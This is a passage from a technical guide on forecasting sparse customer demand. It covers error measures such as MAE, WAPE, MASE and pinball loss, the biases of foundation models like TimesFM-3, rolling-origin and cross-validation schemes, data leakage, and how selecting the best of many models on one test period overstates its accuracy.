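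4. Split the group only if this improves held-out forecasts. In Bai and Chu's tests on five datasets, finer groups changed the error by less than 0.6%. A known difference, such as between business accounts and households, is a better starting point than a search through many possible groupings.

### Foundation models as an extreme form of pooling

A foundation model is trained on series from many sources, so it pools information far more widely than a company can with its own data. It can therefore identify a common seasonal pattern in a record too short to estimate that pattern by itself, as TimesFM-3 did with two years of simulated monthly data.

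That breadth does not replace pooling within the company. A foundation model that receives one series at a time cannot use a December peak shared by 100 similar products. A forecaster can add that information by dividing each series by the group's seasonal indices before forecasting, then multiplying the forecasts by the same indices. For individual customers with sparse histories, wider pooling may not help, as Schoess and von Wangenheim found with Amazon customers.

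## Choosing an error measure for sparse demand

When most periods have no orders, a useless forecast can score best on some popular error measures. Suppose a user orders one unit on 3 days in 10, at random. A forecast of zero for every day is off by one unit on the days with orders, so its mean absolute error is 0.30. A forecast of 0.3 units a day, the user's true average, is off by 0.3 on the days without orders and by 0.7 on the others, so its mean absolute error is 0.42. The zero forecast scores better, but a shop that relied on it would never stock the product. Under mean squared error, the average forecast scores better, with 0.21 against 0.30 for the zero forecast.

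### Why absolute error favours zero

Raising a constant forecast by a small amount increases the absolute error on days when demand is below the forecast and reduces it by the same amount on days when demand is above it. The total error falls only if demand exceeds the forecast on more than half of the days. The median therefore has the lowest total absolute error of any constant forecast, and it is zero whenever more than half of the days have no demand.

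Squared error favours the mean. For a constant forecast,

mean squared error = variance of demand + (forecast − mean demand)².

The user's daily demand has a variance of 0.21, and a forecast of zero adds 0.3² = 0.09.

In *When Does Pooling Pay?* (Bai and Chu, 2025), a forecast of zero for everything had the lowest mean absolute error on three of the five datasets. On the Royal Air Force spare parts, its error was 1.17 units, compared with 2.17 for TSB, the best of the ordinary methods. The zero forecast was only slightly worse on squared error, with an RMSSE of 1.635 compared with 1.625 for the best method. When demand is this rare, most of the squared error comes from orders that no method can predict.

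Bai and Chu also simulated products whose true groups they knew. In all six settings, using the true groups improved the likelihood score, which measures how much probability a forecast gave to what happened, but made the mean absolute error worse.

### The main measures

In this table, an error is the forecast minus actual demand. A shortfall is the amount by which demand exceeds the forecast, and an excess is the amount by which the forecast exceeds demand.

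| Measure | Formula | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | mean error | Whether forecasts are too high or too low overall |
| MAE | mean absolute error | The size of a typical error, in units |
| MAPE | mean of (absolute error ÷ actual demand) | The size of errors relative to each period's demand |
| WAPE | sum of absolute errors ÷ sum of actual demand | The size of errors relative to total demand |
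| MASE | MAE ÷ in-sample MAE of a naive forecast | Comparing absolute errors across series of different sizes |
| RMSSE | √(mean squared error ÷ in-sample mean squared error of a naive forecast) | The same comparison for forecasts of the mean |
| Pinball loss at quantile q | mean of [q × shortfall + (1 − q) × excess] | Judging a forecast of the level that demand should stay within with probability q |

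Some papers reverse the sign of the bias. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) defines it as actual demand minus the forecast, so a positive value there means under-forecasting.

The next table applies the measures to the user who orders on 3 days in 10. It adds a third forecast, one unit every day. MASE and RMSSE are scaled by the error of the one-day naive forecast.

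| Measure | Forecast 0 | Forecast 0.3 | Forecast 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | −0.30 | 0 | +0.70 |
| MAE | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| MAPE, ignoring empty days | 100% | 70% | 0% |
| WAPE | 100% | 140% | 233% |
| MASE | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| RMSSE | 0.85 | 0.71 | 1.29 |
| Pinball loss, 90% quantile | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

MAPE divides by zero on the seven empty days. Some software ignores those days, which gives a perfect score to a forecast more than three times too high. Symmetric MAPE divides by the average of forecast and actual demand instead. As Hewamalage and colleagues explain, it gives the maximum error of 200% to any nonzero forecast in an empty period, however small.

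WAPE avoids most division by zero, but it is still based on absolute error, so a useful forecast for a sparse user can easily score worse than an all-zero forecast, whose WAPE is always exactly 100%. MASE also favors all-zero forecasts. A MASE below 1 does not prove that a method beats the naive forecast on new data, because the scale comes from the training period and usually from one-step-ahead forecasts.

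Pinball loss at the 50% quantile is half the absolute error. At higher quantiles, it penalizes a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high. The user's true 90% quantile is one unit a day, so the forecast of one unit has the lowest loss in the last row. At any quantile below 70%, the best forecast for this user is still zero.

### Averaging over users or over demand

WAPE has two versions that can give very different results. Pooled WAPE adds up errors and demand across all users before dividing, so heavy users dominate it. Per-user WAPE is the average of the WAPEs calculated for each user. In the concentrated service described earlier, the same forecasts scored 19% pooled and 99% per user. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a pharmaceutical sales forecasting system, reports both kinds of summary. It also reports bias separately for each series, because over-forecasts in one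 region can cancel under-forecasts in another.

Per-user WAPE is undefined for anyone who orders nothing during the test period. A user who orders on one day in 30 has a 39% chance of ordering nothing in a four-week test. Dropping such users removes the cases in which any positive forecast was too high, so the average makes methods that over-forecast look more accurate than they are. *Phorecaster365* instead reports how much of the data each undefined result affects.

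Averaging MASE over users gives the most weight to users with the fewest orders. Suppose a user has placed one order in 100 days, somewhere mid-record. The naive forecast is wrong on the day of the order and the day after, so its in-sample error is only 2/99, or about 0.02. If the user then orders one unit in a ten-day test and the forecast was zero, the MASE is 4.95. The same zero forecast scores about 0.71 for a user who orders on 3 days in 10, so one nearly inactive user adds as much to the average as seven regular ones.

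Dividing the average error of all users by their average in-sample naive error avoids this, but it brings back the influence of heavy users. Counting the users for whom one method beats another avoids the scaling problem, but it ignores the size of the differences, so a method can win the count while failing badly for a minority of users.

### The all-zero forecast against foundation models

Ebrahim and El-Kotory's simulation shows how much the choice of measure can matter. On the intermittent series, where 30% of periods had demand, TimesFM-3 at first looked clearly superior, with a MASE 22% to 27% lower than the best general-purpose classical method's. It also beat all six methods designed for intermittent demand at every series length.

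Ebrahim and El-Kotory then added the all-zero forecast, which had the lowest MASE at every length. The table gives the range over the four lengths, with bias on the same scale as MASE.

| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zero | 0.668–0.718 | 0.785–0.825 | −0.72 to −0.67 |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.683–0.780 | 0.774–0.806 | −0.67 to −0.57 |
| TimesFM-3, mean of its quantiles | 0.915–1.002 | 0.694–0.760 | −0.06 to −0.01 |
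| Historical mean | 0.924–0.975 | 0.692–0.744 | −0.07 to −0.02 |

TimesFM-3 returns nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and uses the median as its point forecast. Compared with the all-zero forecast, whose bias equals the whole of demand, TimesFM-3's median missed about four-fifths of demand or more. Chronos-2 and Chronos-Bolt, two foundation models from Amazon, had the same problem. Their MASE was at most 0.79, but their bias was between −0.66 and −0.54.

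Replacing the median with the mean of the nine quantiles removed nearly all of the bias. TimesFM-3 then matched the historical mean. But its MASE rose by about a third, so someone who judged the models by MASE would have rejected the correction.

The full set of quantiles gave a similar result. TimesFM-3's average pinball loss was about 15% lower than the classical methods', but those methods used normal distributions, which allow negative demand. The quantiles of each series' past values had a slightly lower loss than TimesFM-3 at every length.

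Counting the series on which each forecast was more accurate would have favored the naive forecast. TimesFM-3 had a lower average error but was slightly less accurate on 65% to 72% of the series. This is probably because the naive forecast repeats the last value, which is zero about 70% of the time. When that value is zero, the naive forecast predicts zero for every period. Otherwise, it predicts a full order in every period.

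Demand in this simulation was independent over time, so a foundation model could still do better where demand clusters, fades or follows a schedule. The error measures conflict whenever more than half of the periods are likely to be empty, whether or not demand is independent over time.

Hewamalage and colleagues cite evidence that many error measures agree on the best methods in large samples, but this agreement may not hold for sparse demand. They recommend squared errors for intermittent series and warn against comparing methods when only one was trained on the measure used in the test.

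### Accuracy and service in a spare-parts benchmark

A company that stocks spare parts cares whether it can fill orders. Chin and colleagues tested 38 forecasting methods on data from a logistics operator whose customers often order several parts together. An order counted as filled only if every part was available. The researchers replayed 20,330 real orders for 3,828 parts, using the same stock rule for every method:

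target stock = monthly forecast × 7 + safety factor × forecast uncertainty × √7.

The seven months are a six-month delivery time plus one month between reviews.

The more accurate methods tended to fill fewer orders. The correlation between a method's accuracy rank and its service rank was −0.555, with a 95% interval from −0.78 to −0.26. It stayed negative at every service target from 70% to 95%.

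| Method | MASE, as the study defines it | Orders filled | Stock relative to naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted moving average | 0.80 | 56% | 0.96 |
| Chronos-Bolt (small) | 0.90 | 57% | 0.54 |
| TimesFM | 1.04 | 54% | 0.37 |
| Naive | 1.15 | 63% | 1.00 |
| TSB | 1.51 | 79% | 1.22 |
| Croston | 3.38 | 86% | 1.42 |
| ADIDA | 3.55 | 91% | 1.49 |

The direction of the bias explains much of this. Under the stock rule, raising a forecast by one unit a month raises the target by seven units. In a sample of 500 parts, Croston's method over-forecast by an average of 8.9 units per part over a year, while TimesFM under-forecast by 8.3. Croston's over-forecasting therefore acted as extra safety stock.

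Chin and colleagues confirmed the trade-off by multiplying TimesFM's forecasts by different constants. Cutting the forecasts by a quarter gave the lowest error but reduced the share of demand periods fully served from 64% to 59%. Raising them by 39% removed most of the bias and increased that share to 68%, but required 1.76 times the stock.

They also changed how Chronos-2 rescales its input, centring each series on its average non-zero demand instead of its overall average. This raised the share of complete orders from 54% to 63%, but it also raised the forecast error. The TimesFM-3 simulation suggests that using the mean of a model's quantiles instead of its median is another correction worth testing.

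The inaccurate methods filled more orders largely because they held more stock, which a company can also do on purpose, so these results don't mean that less accurate forecasts are better. When each method used the safety factor that minimised its costs, the correlation weakened to −0.28 and was no longer significant at the 5% level. With the factor that maximised service, it was −0.38. However, raising the safety factor could not fully make up for low forecasts. TimesFM and the weighted moving average still filled only 57% to 63% of orders at the largest factor tested.

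The study's unusual version of MASE may also exaggerate the conflict. Standard MASE divides the forecast's error by an error from the training period. This version divides each part's error over six months by a reference forecast's error over the same six months. The reference forecast is the average of the last three training months. If it is exactly right, its error is zero, and the score is the raw error in units.

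For a part with no demand in any of those nine months, the reference forecast has zero error. A forecast of half a unit a month then adds 3 points to the average, while a forecast of zero adds nothing. The score therefore penalises methods such as Croston's and ADIDA for the same positive forecasts that improve their service. Chin and colleagues report that rankings barely changed when they scaled errors by other naive forecasts. But when they pooled errors before dividing, foundation models replaced the weighted moving average at the top of the ranking. The 38 methods did not include an all-zero forecast, which would have shown how much the score rewards low forecasts.

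Missed seasonality is a less likely explanation. The study's four tests for a yearly cycle flagged few of the operator's parts and at most 2.4% of the air force parts. The tests could easily miss a weak cycle in records where 70% or more of the months have no demand, but a cycle that weak would probably not have changed the ranking much.

The result does not hold for smoother demand. To compare datasets without order records, Chin and colleagues used a simpler measure, the share of demand periods in which stock covered all demand. The correlation between this share and accuracy was −0.58 for the operator's parts, −0.17 for the air force parts and +0.36 for 250 M5 products, which had zero demand in only about 5% of test months.

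*Forecast accuracy and inventory performance* (Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2025), a separate study of M5 data, also supports a weak link between the two that depends on costs. Chin and colleagues describe its result as weakly positive. Theodorou and colleagues found that accuracy mattered more when holding stock cost at least as much as losing sales. When lost sales cost more, the most accurate method was not always the best choice, especially for intermittent products.

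### Matching the measure to the stock decision

Pinball loss connects forecast errors to costs. If each missing unit costs a and each leftover unit costs b, then over a single ordering period

average cost = (a + b) × pinball loss at quantile a ÷ (a + b).

A company should stock the 90% quantile of demand when a missing unit costs nine times as much as a leftover one. If the two costs are equal, it should stock the median, and its cost is proportional to absolute error. Ordinary accuracy is therefore a poor guide to cost when shortages are much more expensive than surpluses, which fits Theodorou and colleagues' finding.

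The forecast must also cover the same period as the decision. Suppose the shop orders once every 30 days for the user who buys on 3 days in 10. Demand over the 30 days has a median of 9 units and a 90% quantile of 12, but the daily medians add up to 0 and the daily 90% quantiles add up to 30. Scoring the 30-day total shows how poor the all-zero forecast is. Its average absolute error is 9 units, compared with about 2 for a forecast of 9.

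Timing matters too, and ordinary measures treat it crudely. *A New Metric for Lumpy and Intermittent Demand Forecasts* (Martin, Spitzer and Kühl, 2020) proposes a measure that treats each forecast as a delivery to an imaginary warehouse and each order as a withdrawal. In each period, it penalizes every unit in storage and every unit a customer is waiting for. In the paper's example, one model forecasts an order of eight units one period too early, and another forecasts only four of the eight, also one period early. The second model has the lower root mean squared error (RMSE), 2.39 against 3.02. With waiting weighted three times as heavily as storage, the first model has the lower error on the warehouse measure, 0.14 against 2.00.

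The new measure is better suited to businesses whose customers wait for late parts than to shops that lose the sale. Periods in stock, an earlier measure of the same kind, adds surpluses and shortages with opposite signs, so a forecast can score well because the two cancel.

### Which measures to report

| Purpose | Measures | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Point forecast of average demand | RMSSE and bias | Historical mean, all zero, seasonal naive |
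| Range of possible demand | Pinball loss at several quantiles, coverage in periods with demand | Past values used as the distribution, all zero |
| Stock or capacity | Cost, or service together with stock held | Current rule, historical mean with the same safety rule |

For point forecasts, the forecaster should report both measures separately for heavy and light users. The forecaster can also include WAPE, which is easier to explain to managers, as long as the 100% WAPE of an all-zero forecast appears next to it.

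An error measure for forecast distributions must include at least one quantile above the share of empty periods. On the air force parts, where about 90% of months are empty, Bai and Chu found that the all-zero forecast had the lowest pinball loss at the 90% quantile, and other forecasts beat it only at 95% and above. Spiliotis, Makridakis and colleagues also stress in *Product sales probabilistic forecasting* that setting safety stock requires estimates of the upper part of the sales distribution. TimesFM-3's quantiles stop at 90%, which is too low for many spare parts.

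Coverage, the share of actual values that fall inside a forecast interval, can also mislead when most values are zero. For the air force parts, an interval containing only zero covered 92% of all months but none of the months with demand.

Replaying past orders is the most direct test for stock decisions. The comparison should hold either stock or service equal, so that a method cannot score better just by ordering more. When Chin and colleagues compared two corrections to Chronos-2, both at an 85% service level, one needed about 1.6 times as much stock as the other. A capacity planner can similarly compare how often demand exceeds capacity when average capacity is the same under each forecast.

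## Splitting the data into training and held-out parts

The simplest held-out test sets aside the end of the record. With 104 weeks of sales, a forecaster could fit a model to the first 96 weeks, forecast the last eight and compare the forecasts with actual sales. This test resembles real use, because the model is fitted without any data from the weeks it forecasts. But the result depends on one forecast origin. If the last eight weeks include Christmas, the test mainly measures how well the model forecasts Christmas. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that, for a single series, the test also gives only one error for each number of weeks ahead.

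### A rolling-origin schedule

A rolling-origin test repeats the holdout from several origins. For example, the first origin might be week 52, with each forecast covering eight weeks and the origin moving forward four weeks at a time.

| Origin | Training weeks, growing window | Training weeks, fixed-length window | Test weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 52 | 1–52 | 1–52 | 53–60 |
| Week 56 | 1–56 | 5–56 | 57–64 |
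| Week 60 | 1–60 | 9–60 | 61–68 |
| … | … | … | … |
| Week 96 | 1–96 | 45–96 | 97–104 |

Week 96 is the last possible origin, since a later one would need sales data beyond week 104. That gives (96 − 52)/4 + 1 = 12 origins.

A growing window uses all the data available at each origin. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasting, uses one partly because some of its series were short. A fixed-length window drops the oldest data, which can help when demand has changed. It also keeps the amount of training data constant, so forecasts from later origins can't be more accurate just because their models had a longer record. The test should use the same window and refitting schedule that the company will use in practice.

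The 12 origins produce 96 weekly forecasts, but these cover only 52 different weeks, one for each calendar week, so they test only once whether a yearly cycle repeats. If a competitor's closure made the second December unusually busy, every forecast of that December will be too low, and adding more origins will not add another December. Each unseen repeat of a cycle in the test period provides one independent test. The same 52 weeks contain one repeat of a yearly cycle, 12 of a monthly one and, in daily data, 52 of a weekly one. Testing a yearly cycle three times requires five years of data, including two for the first fit.

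Published tests often cover only one unseen year, even when they include thousands of products and many forecast origins. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), for example, used a test period of 364 days for daily series and 52 weeks for weekly ones.

The schedule also never tests the model the company will finally use. None of the 12 training sets contains two complete years, while the final model will have exactly two. If the software fits a yearly pattern only when it has two complete cycles, the pattern will appear for the first time in the final model. A later first origin would give the models more history but leave less of the year to test. Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, proves that this trade-off is unavoidable when all training data come before the test data, because the smallest training set's share of the record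 plus the share tested cannot exceed 1. Here, both shares are one-half. Li adds that short training sets tend to favour simple models.

Growing training sets also overlap, so their results are not independent. To avoid this, *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) divided a ship's fuel record into three separate blocks, fitting a model to the first 90% of each block and testing it on the rest. This works for a long record with short cycles, but dividing 104 weeks into three would leave about 35 weeks per block, less than one yearly cycle.

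### The dispute over cross-validation

K-fold cross-validation divides the observations into K groups, usually at random. It holds out each group in turn and fits the model to the others. The method is attractive for short records because every observation is used for testing once and each fit still uses most of the record.

Randomly splitting a time series lets the model train on weeks that come after the ones it is tested on. If a forecaster divides 104 weeks into five random groups and holds one out, a held-out week has at least one neighbouring week in the training data about 96% of the time. The model can then estimate demand in a December week from the weeks next to it. This tests whether the model can fill a gap in a December it was partly trained on, which is much easier than forecasting the next December.

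Li measured this leak on a series of 3,000 random values, which cannot be predicted from past values. The target at each date was the sum of the next 20 values. The inputs were moving averages of past values, and the model copied the target from the date with the most similar inputs. The correct correlation between forecast and outcome is zero, but random five-fold cross-validation gave 0.32. Targets one step apart share 19 of their 20 values, so the model could score well by copying the target from an adjacent date. The same problem arises when a company makes a daily forecast of total demand over the next 28 days.

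Random splits are valid for some models. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) show in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* that K-fold cross-validation can be used for purely autoregressive models with uncorrelated errors. An autoregressive model forecasts each value from a fixed number of earlier values. If it captures all the dependence between values, its errors are uncorrelated. The errors in the training weeks then don't help predict the error in a held-out week, even an adjacent one.

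If the model misses some of the dependence, such as a weekly pattern, its errors remain correlated and cross-validation overstates its accuracy. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend checking for this with a Ljung–Box test, which tests several autocorrelations of the errors together. The R function that Caceres and Hyndman describe in *CVar* includes this test, with 24 lags by default. The result also requires a stationary series, one whose average, variance and autocorrelations stay the same over time. It does not cover models that add calendar effects or other outside inputs.

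In *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (2019), Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič compared 11 testing procedures on 62 real series and three kinds of simulated series. They applied each procedure to the first 70% of a series to estimate a model's error, then measured the model's actual error on the last 30%. On the simulated series, which were all stationary, cross-validation generally gave better estimates than a single holdout, as Bergmeir and colleagues had found.

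On the real series, however, the best procedure overall was a repeated holdout, which picks ten random dates, trains on the stretch before each one and tests on the stretch after it. Ordinary cross-validation ranked first on the 31 stationary series but was among the worst on the other 31. Cross-validation tended to underestimate the error, while the procedures that kept the data in time order tended to overestimate it.

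Hewamalage and colleagues object that the models in this comparison had no way to handle changes such as a trend. They argue that cross-validation can still be valid if the forecaster first removes the trend and seasonality and the remainder is stationary. The series were also half-hourly, hourly or daily, most had thousands of observations, and the models forecast only one step ahead. The study is therefore weak evidence about forecasting eight weeks ahead from two years of weekly sales. For a cycle model, a time-ordered test is safer because it checks whether the pattern continues in later data, which is what the forecaster needs to know. Random cross-validation is best kept for autoregressive models on short, stationary series.

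### Blocks and gaps

Blocked cross-validation holds out continuous stretches instead of scattered observations. In Li's experiment, this reduced the false correlation from 0.32 to 0.004, although the models trained on just as much future data. The false correlation arose because training points were close to the test points. Removing all training points within two steps of each test point lowered it from 0.34 to 0.13, and removing those within ten steps lowered it to 0.01.

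Splitting the data into blocks with gaps between them doesn't show how a model would handle a change in demand if the training data includes later periods, because those periods already reflect the change. It also doesn't provide more tests of a yearly cycle. With two years of data, a blocked test can forecast each year from the other, but both forecasts compare the same two years.

Even when the data are split in time order, training targets can leak information from the test period. Suppose a model forecasts demand eight weeks ahead and the first test forecast is made in week 52. A training example from week 50 has demand in week 58 as its target, which is still unknown in week 52. The last usable example is from week 44, so the forecaster must remove the seven examples from weeks 45 to 51. *4Cast Lab* (2026) explains that, in general, a forecast h periods ahead needs a gap of h − 1 periods.

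The gap must be longer if the outcome takes time to confirm. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) added 60 trading days for the longest input window, 20 for the forecast horizon and about seven to confirm that an event had happened, then used a gap of 140 days to be safe. If a company counts customers as lost after 12 weeks without an order, its gap must include those 12 weeks. Overlapping inputs are less of a problem when all training data come before the held-out data, because the company will know past demand when it makes a forecast.

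Forecasters should also split the data before cutting it into input windows. Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, trained a neural network on 1,462 daily temperatures and compared splitting first with creating the windows first. Creating the windows first lowered the apparent error by up to 20.5% in ten-fold cross-validation, but typically by less than 5% in tests that kept the data in time order. These figures come from a single temperature series, so the size of the effect may differ for demand.

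### Known users and new users

A company needs a different split depending on whether it wants forecasts for its current users, for users who aren't in the training data, or for new users in a later period.

| Forecasts for | Training data | Held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Known users in the future | All users, up to the origin | The same users, after the origin |
| New users | Most users | Other users, over the same period |
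| New users in the future | Most users, up to the origin | Other users, after the origin |

*INTENT* (2026), a benchmark built from records of user activity, holds out 10% of users and applies a cutoff date, so it can report all three results separately. This takes a lot of data. If 80% of orders come before the cutoff and the held-out users are typical, 72% of orders are available for training, and only 2% come from held-out users after the cutoff. *INTENT* therefore sets a minimum of 1,000 users for each group.

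Held-out users may have joined years ago, so they can differ from people who are about to join. *Bridging the Information Gap* (2026) sorted users by the date of their first conversion and trained on the earliest 100,000. A company that does this must also cut off the training users' records at the start of the test period, or their later orders will give the model information about that period.

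Many studies of recommendation systems split each user's history separately. *Time to Split* (2025) found that 77.3% of 75 papers held out each user's last interaction. But users stop at different times, so the training data can include other users' later activity, as *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) notes. If one user's last order was in March, the model that predicts it may have been trained on other users' orders after a price cut in June. *Next Period Recommendation Reality Check* (2021) cites a comparison in which such future data sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it, so a forecaster can't simply correct for its effect.

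This split is even less suitable for forecasting demand. Every user has an order in the test data, so it cannot show whether the model correctly predicts which users will order nothing. A single cutoff date for all users avoids both problems.

### Holding out whole users

A test of how well a model works for new users must keep all of each person's records on the same side of the split. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, showed why with smartphone motion data from 30 people doing six activities. When they split the records at random, the model misidentified about 2% of activities, even with data from only two people. When they held out whole people, the error was 27% with two people and fell to about 7% with 30. The random split let the model learn how each test person moved from that person's other records, which would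 not be available for a new person.

Saeb and colleagues also reviewed 62 studies that made clinical predictions from phones or wearable sensors, and found that 28 had split their data by record. Among the studies that reported accuracy, the median error was 5.6% with a split by record and 13% with a split by person, though those studies also differed in other ways. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, changed only the split. They predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from 5,875 voice recordings of 42 patients. When the split kept each patient's recordings together, the share of variation that the model explained fell from 10.5% to −3.7%, which is worse than predicting the same average for everyone.

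Holding out whole users is the wrong test for known users, whose past orders the company will have. Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017) disagree about how widely to use this split in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, a reply to the study. Varoquaux supports it for diagnosing new patients but recommends holding out later measurements when the aim is to follow a known patient. Little warns that holding out whole people can make a model look too weak when people differ greatly, because the training data may contain nobody like the person held out. Little suggests running both splits, since a large difference between the results may show that the model is recognising individuals.

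Records can also share an event rather than a user. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) predicted which lines of software would be deleted first, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.83 when lines from the same file were kept on the same side of the split, about 0.75 when lines added in the same change were kept together, and 0.72 when the model was trained on earlier data and tested on later data. A third of the model's apparent advantage over guessing disappeared in the time-ordered test. Orders from one promotion could create a similar leak if they fall on both sides of a split.

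When a few users dominate demand, a random sample may not represent total demand. In the service where ten of 1,000 users account for 90% of demand, a random 10% holdout has about a 35% chance of containing no heavy users. The company should sample heavy and light users separately, classifying them by their demand before the forecast origin.

### Leaks in sparse user data

Leakage can happen before anyone fits a model. Four kinds are especially likely with infrequent users.

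One mistake is choosing users by their activity during the test. *Understanding the Core* (2025) included only users with at least three sessions and tested on the last one. That is reasonable for predicting what a returning user will choose, but not for predicting how much users will order. If users have a 1 in 30 chance of ordering each day, they average 0.93 orders in a four-week test, but those who order at least once average 1.52. If the test includes only these users, a correct forecast will look 39% too low. The list of users should stay the same when they are selected again with all data after the forecast origin deleted.

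Computing seasonal indices or scaling factors from the whole record also leaks held-out data into the forecast. Suppose two years of monthly data contain only noise, and the second year is held out. A seasonal naive forecast has an expected squared error of twice the noise variance. Forecasting each month with its average over both years appears to cut the error to half the noise variance, because the held-out value makes up half of that average. A flat average of the first year has an error of 1.08 times the noise variance, so the leak makes a false cycle look better than the correct model. An analyst can check for a leak by recalculating the indices at each forecast origin from earlier data only and seeing whether the error rises.

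Choosing the cycle's period from the whole record is a similar mistake. In another test, Datta and Miranda Soberanis selected the most useful of 22,277 gene measurements from 59 people. Including the held-out people's diagnoses in the selection raised the AUC from 0.711 to 0.998. Selecting measurements by their variance, without using the diagnoses, did not inflate the result.

Smoothing can also carry test data into the training data. A centred seven-day average on the last training day includes the first three test days, so even if daily demand is pure noise, the average has a correlation of 0.38 with the next day's demand. This leak can be detected by cutting off the data at the origin and smoothing it again, which changes the last few values. They stay the same if the average uses only past days.

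Dropping users who left makes demand look more stable than it was. Suppose 1,000 users order equal amounts, 200 of them leave before the test, and the model assumes everyone stays. Its forecast of total demand is 25% too high. If the company's database contains only current customers, the same model appears exactly right. Requiring users to appear in both the training and test periods has a similar effect, and *Exploring Data Splitting Strategies for the Evaluation of Recommendation Models* (2020) notes that it can leave a much smaller set of users. If the departed users are already missing, an analyst can detect this leak by comparing the remaining users' total orders before the forecast origin with the sales the company recorded at the time, but not by deleting the test data.

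Pre-trained models need another check because their training data may have included the test series. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), cleaning the test dataset cannot remove what a model has already learned. A low error doesn't prove that the model memorised the data, since some series are easy to forecast. The safest test uses the company's own demand data, recorded after the model's release.

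### Keeping enough orders in the test

A test can include many infrequent users and still contain few orders. Suppose 200 users each order once every ten weeks on average, at random times. An eight-week test will contain about 160 orders, and that total will typically vary by 8% due to chance. With 20 users, the test will contain about 16 orders, and the total will typically vary by 25%.

Rolling origins can make the test look larger than it is. In the 12-origin schedule, the forecasts for these 200 users would cover about 1,920 orders, but only 1,040 distinct ones, because most weeks appear in two tests. The forecaster should count each order once.

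Setting a minimum number of events for each part can prevent the weakest tests. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* requires at least 20 events for training and five each for validation and testing. But an order rate estimated from five orders has a standard error of about 45%, which is too large for most comparisons between models.

Another approach is to hold out the same amount of data for each person. *Generalized Bayesian Clustering with Regression for Unaligned Longitudinal Binary Data* (2026) held out each patient's last ten tracked days and excluded patients with too few tracked days. In a test of a demand model, requiring a minimum number of orders per user would exclude infrequent users, whose demand is hardest to forecast.

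It is better to include more infrequent users and keep those who order nothing. The company can decide how many it needs from order rates before the origin:

number of users = orders needed ÷ (orders per user per week × weeks in the test).

To reduce the typical chance variation to 5%, the test needs about 400 orders. At one order per user every ten weeks, that takes 500 users over eight weeks. If there are too few users, the company can test over a longer period. It should not keep drawing new samples until one contains enough orders, because that would again select users by their activity during the test.

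## Deciding whether a held-out result can be trusted

If a team tests many models on the same held-out weeks and keeps the one with the lowest error, it has fitted its choice partly to the noise in those weeks. That model's error will usually be lower on those weeks than on new ones, just as a search over many cycle lengths will usually find a cycle in noise.

### Luck in the best of many scores

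Suppose 20 models are equally good, and each model's measured error has a standard error of 3%. If the measured errors are independent, the lowest of the 20 will on average be 1.87 standard errors below the true value, which makes the winner look 5.6% better than it will prove to be on new data.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for the best of N independent scores, measured in standard errors:

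expected best ≈ 0.423 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × z(1 − 1/(eN)),

where e is about 2.718 and z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For 20 scores it gives 1.90, close to the exact 1.87.

Bailey and colleagues wrote about backtests, which simulate how an investment strategy would have performed in the past. They measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above a risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. If an analyst tries ten worthless strategies on one year of data, the best will have an expected annual Sharpe ratio of 1.57, although its true ratio is zero. They added that a held-out test does not solve the problem if nobody counts how many strategies the analyst tried. *Backtest Overfitting in Financial Markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) later introduced an online tool that simulates this overfitting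 for seasonal trading strategies, which resemble cycle models.

Forecasting models are rarely independent, because they are tested on the same weeks. A heatwave that nobody predicted raises all their errors together, and this shared bad luck cannot decide which model wins. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the winner's lucky advantage shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ):

| Equally good models | Independent scores | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.9 |
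|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.6% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 5.6% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 7.5% | 4.8% | 2.4% |

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this similarity for 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a benchmark that researchers had reused for years. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Given their average accuracy, that implies a correlation of about 0.6. Mania and colleagues offer this similarity as one reason the benchmark had remained useful. But ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images, while an eight-week test of 200 infrequent users may contain only 160 orders, so chance affects the demand test's results much more.

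Correlation between the models' scores also makes it easier to find a model that is better. If one model is truly 2% more accurate than the other 19, it will come first about 15% of the time when the scores are independent and about 60% of the time when their correlation is 0.9. The reported accuracy can still be misleading, though, because unusually easy test weeks make every model look more accurate than it is.

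### Choosing on one period and reporting on another

The model with the lowest error on held-out data may owe that result partly to luck. The usual remedy is to choose the model on one held-out set and report its accuracy on another. With 104 weeks of sales, a forecaster could fit 20 models to the first 78 weeks, choose the one with the lowest error over the next 13, refit it to the first 91 weeks and test it on the last 13. Luck that helped the model get chosen will not lower its error in the final test unless the same unusual conditions continue.

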